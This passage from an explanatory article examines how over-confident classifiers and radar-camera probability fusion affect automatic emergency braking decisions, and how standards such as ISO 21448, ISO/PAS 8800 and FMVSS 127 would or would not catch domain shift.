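Correcting over-confidence can also cause needless braking unless the probability taken from the top class goes to the right classes. With the strongest range smoothing described earlier, the label of the most distant training object gives about 5.6% to each wrong class. A network that reproduced those labels exactly would give every distant stop sign a pedestrian probability above the 4.8% braking threshold, and the car would brake for all of them.

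Even with perfect probabilities, such a low threshold causes many false stops. Of the objects with a pedestrian probability of exactly 5%, 19 out of 20 are not pedestrians. A real car has other options, such as warning the driver, slowing gently or taking another measurement. At 50 km/h, it travels only 80 cm in the 57 milliseconds before the next measurement.

The threshold also depends on how much worse missing a pedestrian is than a false stop. If it were 100 times as bad, the threshold would fall to 1%, and if it were only five times as bad, the threshold would rise to 17%. A false stop is worse with a truck close behind than on an empty road, so no single threshold suits every situation.

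### When the radar and the camera disagree

An over-confident radar can also outweigh a correct camera, as in the earlier example of a pedestrian and a stop sign. Whether that changes the braking depends on how the vehicle uses the combined probability. In a second example, suppose that a car and a pedestrian are equally likely beforehand and that the sensors' errors are independent. The radar gives 95% for a car, and the camera gives 80% for a pedestrian.

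The odds in favour of a car are 19 from the radar and 0.25 from the camera. Their product is 4.75, which gives an 83% probability of a car. If the radar is right only 60% of the time at this confidence, its true odds are 1.5. The product is then 0.375, which gives a 73% probability of a pedestrian.

The over-confidence does not necessarily change the braking decision. Even in the first case, the probability of a pedestrian is 17%, above the 4.8% threshold. A system that weighs the consequences of each error would therefore brake, although one that brakes only when "pedestrian" is the most probable class would drive on. Keeping all the probabilities until the final decision thus protects against some over-confidence.

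That protection fails once the radar's confidence in "car" exceeds about 98.8%, because the combined probability of a pedestrian then falls below the threshold, even though the camera's estimate is still 80%. At 99% radar confidence, the combined probability is 3.9%. A softmax network can easily produce confidences this high.

Treating the two sensors' errors as independent is also a strong assumption. Both sensors may misclassify a person pushing a bicycle, and multiplying their odds then counts the same mistake twice. The physical plausibility check described earlier would not show which class is correct, because it assumes that the object is a car.

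According to the NTSB, Uber's system prioritized some sensors over others and newer detections over older ones, rather than simply multiplying probabilities. The radar detected the pedestrian first and estimated her speed. When the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software discarded that estimate and treated her as a new object with no known speed.

### What a safety standard would have to catch

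Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization, none of which is itself a law, divide these risks by cause. ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including their software. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a fault, for example because a sensor or algorithm cannot handle a situation. ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including machine learning.

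Domain shift falls mainly under the last two. When a network misclassifies a pedestrian on an unfamiliar street, the radar and the processor may both be working correctly. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the fatal trip, and Honda found nothing wrong with the returned parts.

Such a standard would catch a domain shift in practice only if manufacturers provided three kinds of evidence. The first is a record of the roads, weather, objects and sensor settings in the training data, with test results for each. A single accuracy figure would not have shown the failure in heavy snow that Zhang and colleagues found. The second is monitoring after sale, because no test programme covers every combination of fence and traffic. The third is retesting after a change of radar, chirp settings or processing, with a new check of the network's confidence.

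### The braking rules test set manoeuvres

The US rule for automatic emergency braking is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024 for cars and light trucks. It sets performance requirements that a finished vehicle must meet. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* lists the main ones:

- The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in its lane at speeds up to 100 km/h.
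- It must brake automatically for an imminent collision with a vehicle at speeds up to 145 km/h, and with a pedestrian at up to about 72 km/h.
- It must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness.

The rule also includes tests intended to limit false braking (Jacob, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*). The car must alert the driver to malfunctions and, according to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*, to any adjustment to its performance that keeps it from meeting the requirements.

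NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) gives most manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply and small ones a year longer. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying both deadlines by two years. The headline of FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* presents the extension as settled, but the article describes a proposed rule. The existing deadlines remain in force unless NHTSA completes the change. The National Law Review article reported in April 2026 that an industry lawsuit against the standard had been on hold since February 2025.

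One reason for the proposal is that braking systems in 2025 models had difficulty at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests (CollisionWeek, *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline*, 2026). Darkness hardly affects radar, so the difficulty in low light suggests that these systems depend heavily on their cameras to recognise pedestrians, or that their radars can't make up for what the cameras miss. This is an inference, because the published summary doesn't separate the results by sensor.

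Set manoeuvres would catch a domain shift only if it was present on the test track. A network never trained on darkness might fail the night test, but one never trained on snow, or one that had learned to recognise pedestrians by their surroundings, could pass every test and fail later. Manufacturers can also train on the official manoeuvres, which would make the test scene the best represented scene in the network's training data. UN Regulation No. 152, the corresponding rule for cars in countries that apply it, also uses set manoeuvres with vehicle and pedestrian targets.

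The required malfunction alert can warn a driver that the radar is disconnected, and perhaps that it is covered in ice, but it doesn't extend to domain shift. To report a domain shift, the car would have to recognise that the network's answers had become less reliable, and in the 2021 tests the network's confidence barely reflected this.

A change of radar is a partial exception. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and a car with a new radar must still meet the standard. Repeating the test manoeuvres would reveal a change that disrupted braking in general, but might not reveal errors that occurred only on rural roads or beside metal fences.

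After vehicles are sold, the US system relies largely on complaints, defect investigations and recalls. These can expose failures that no test covered, as the Honda case shows, but they take time. NHTSA began investigating the Daimler trucks in May 2023, and the investigation was still active in November 2026, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. Complaints also reveal false stops better than missed pedestrians. A driver whose car brakes on an empty road can tell that something went wrong and report it. When a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, the driver may also have reacted too late, and the crash may look like ordinary human error unless someone examines the sensor data.
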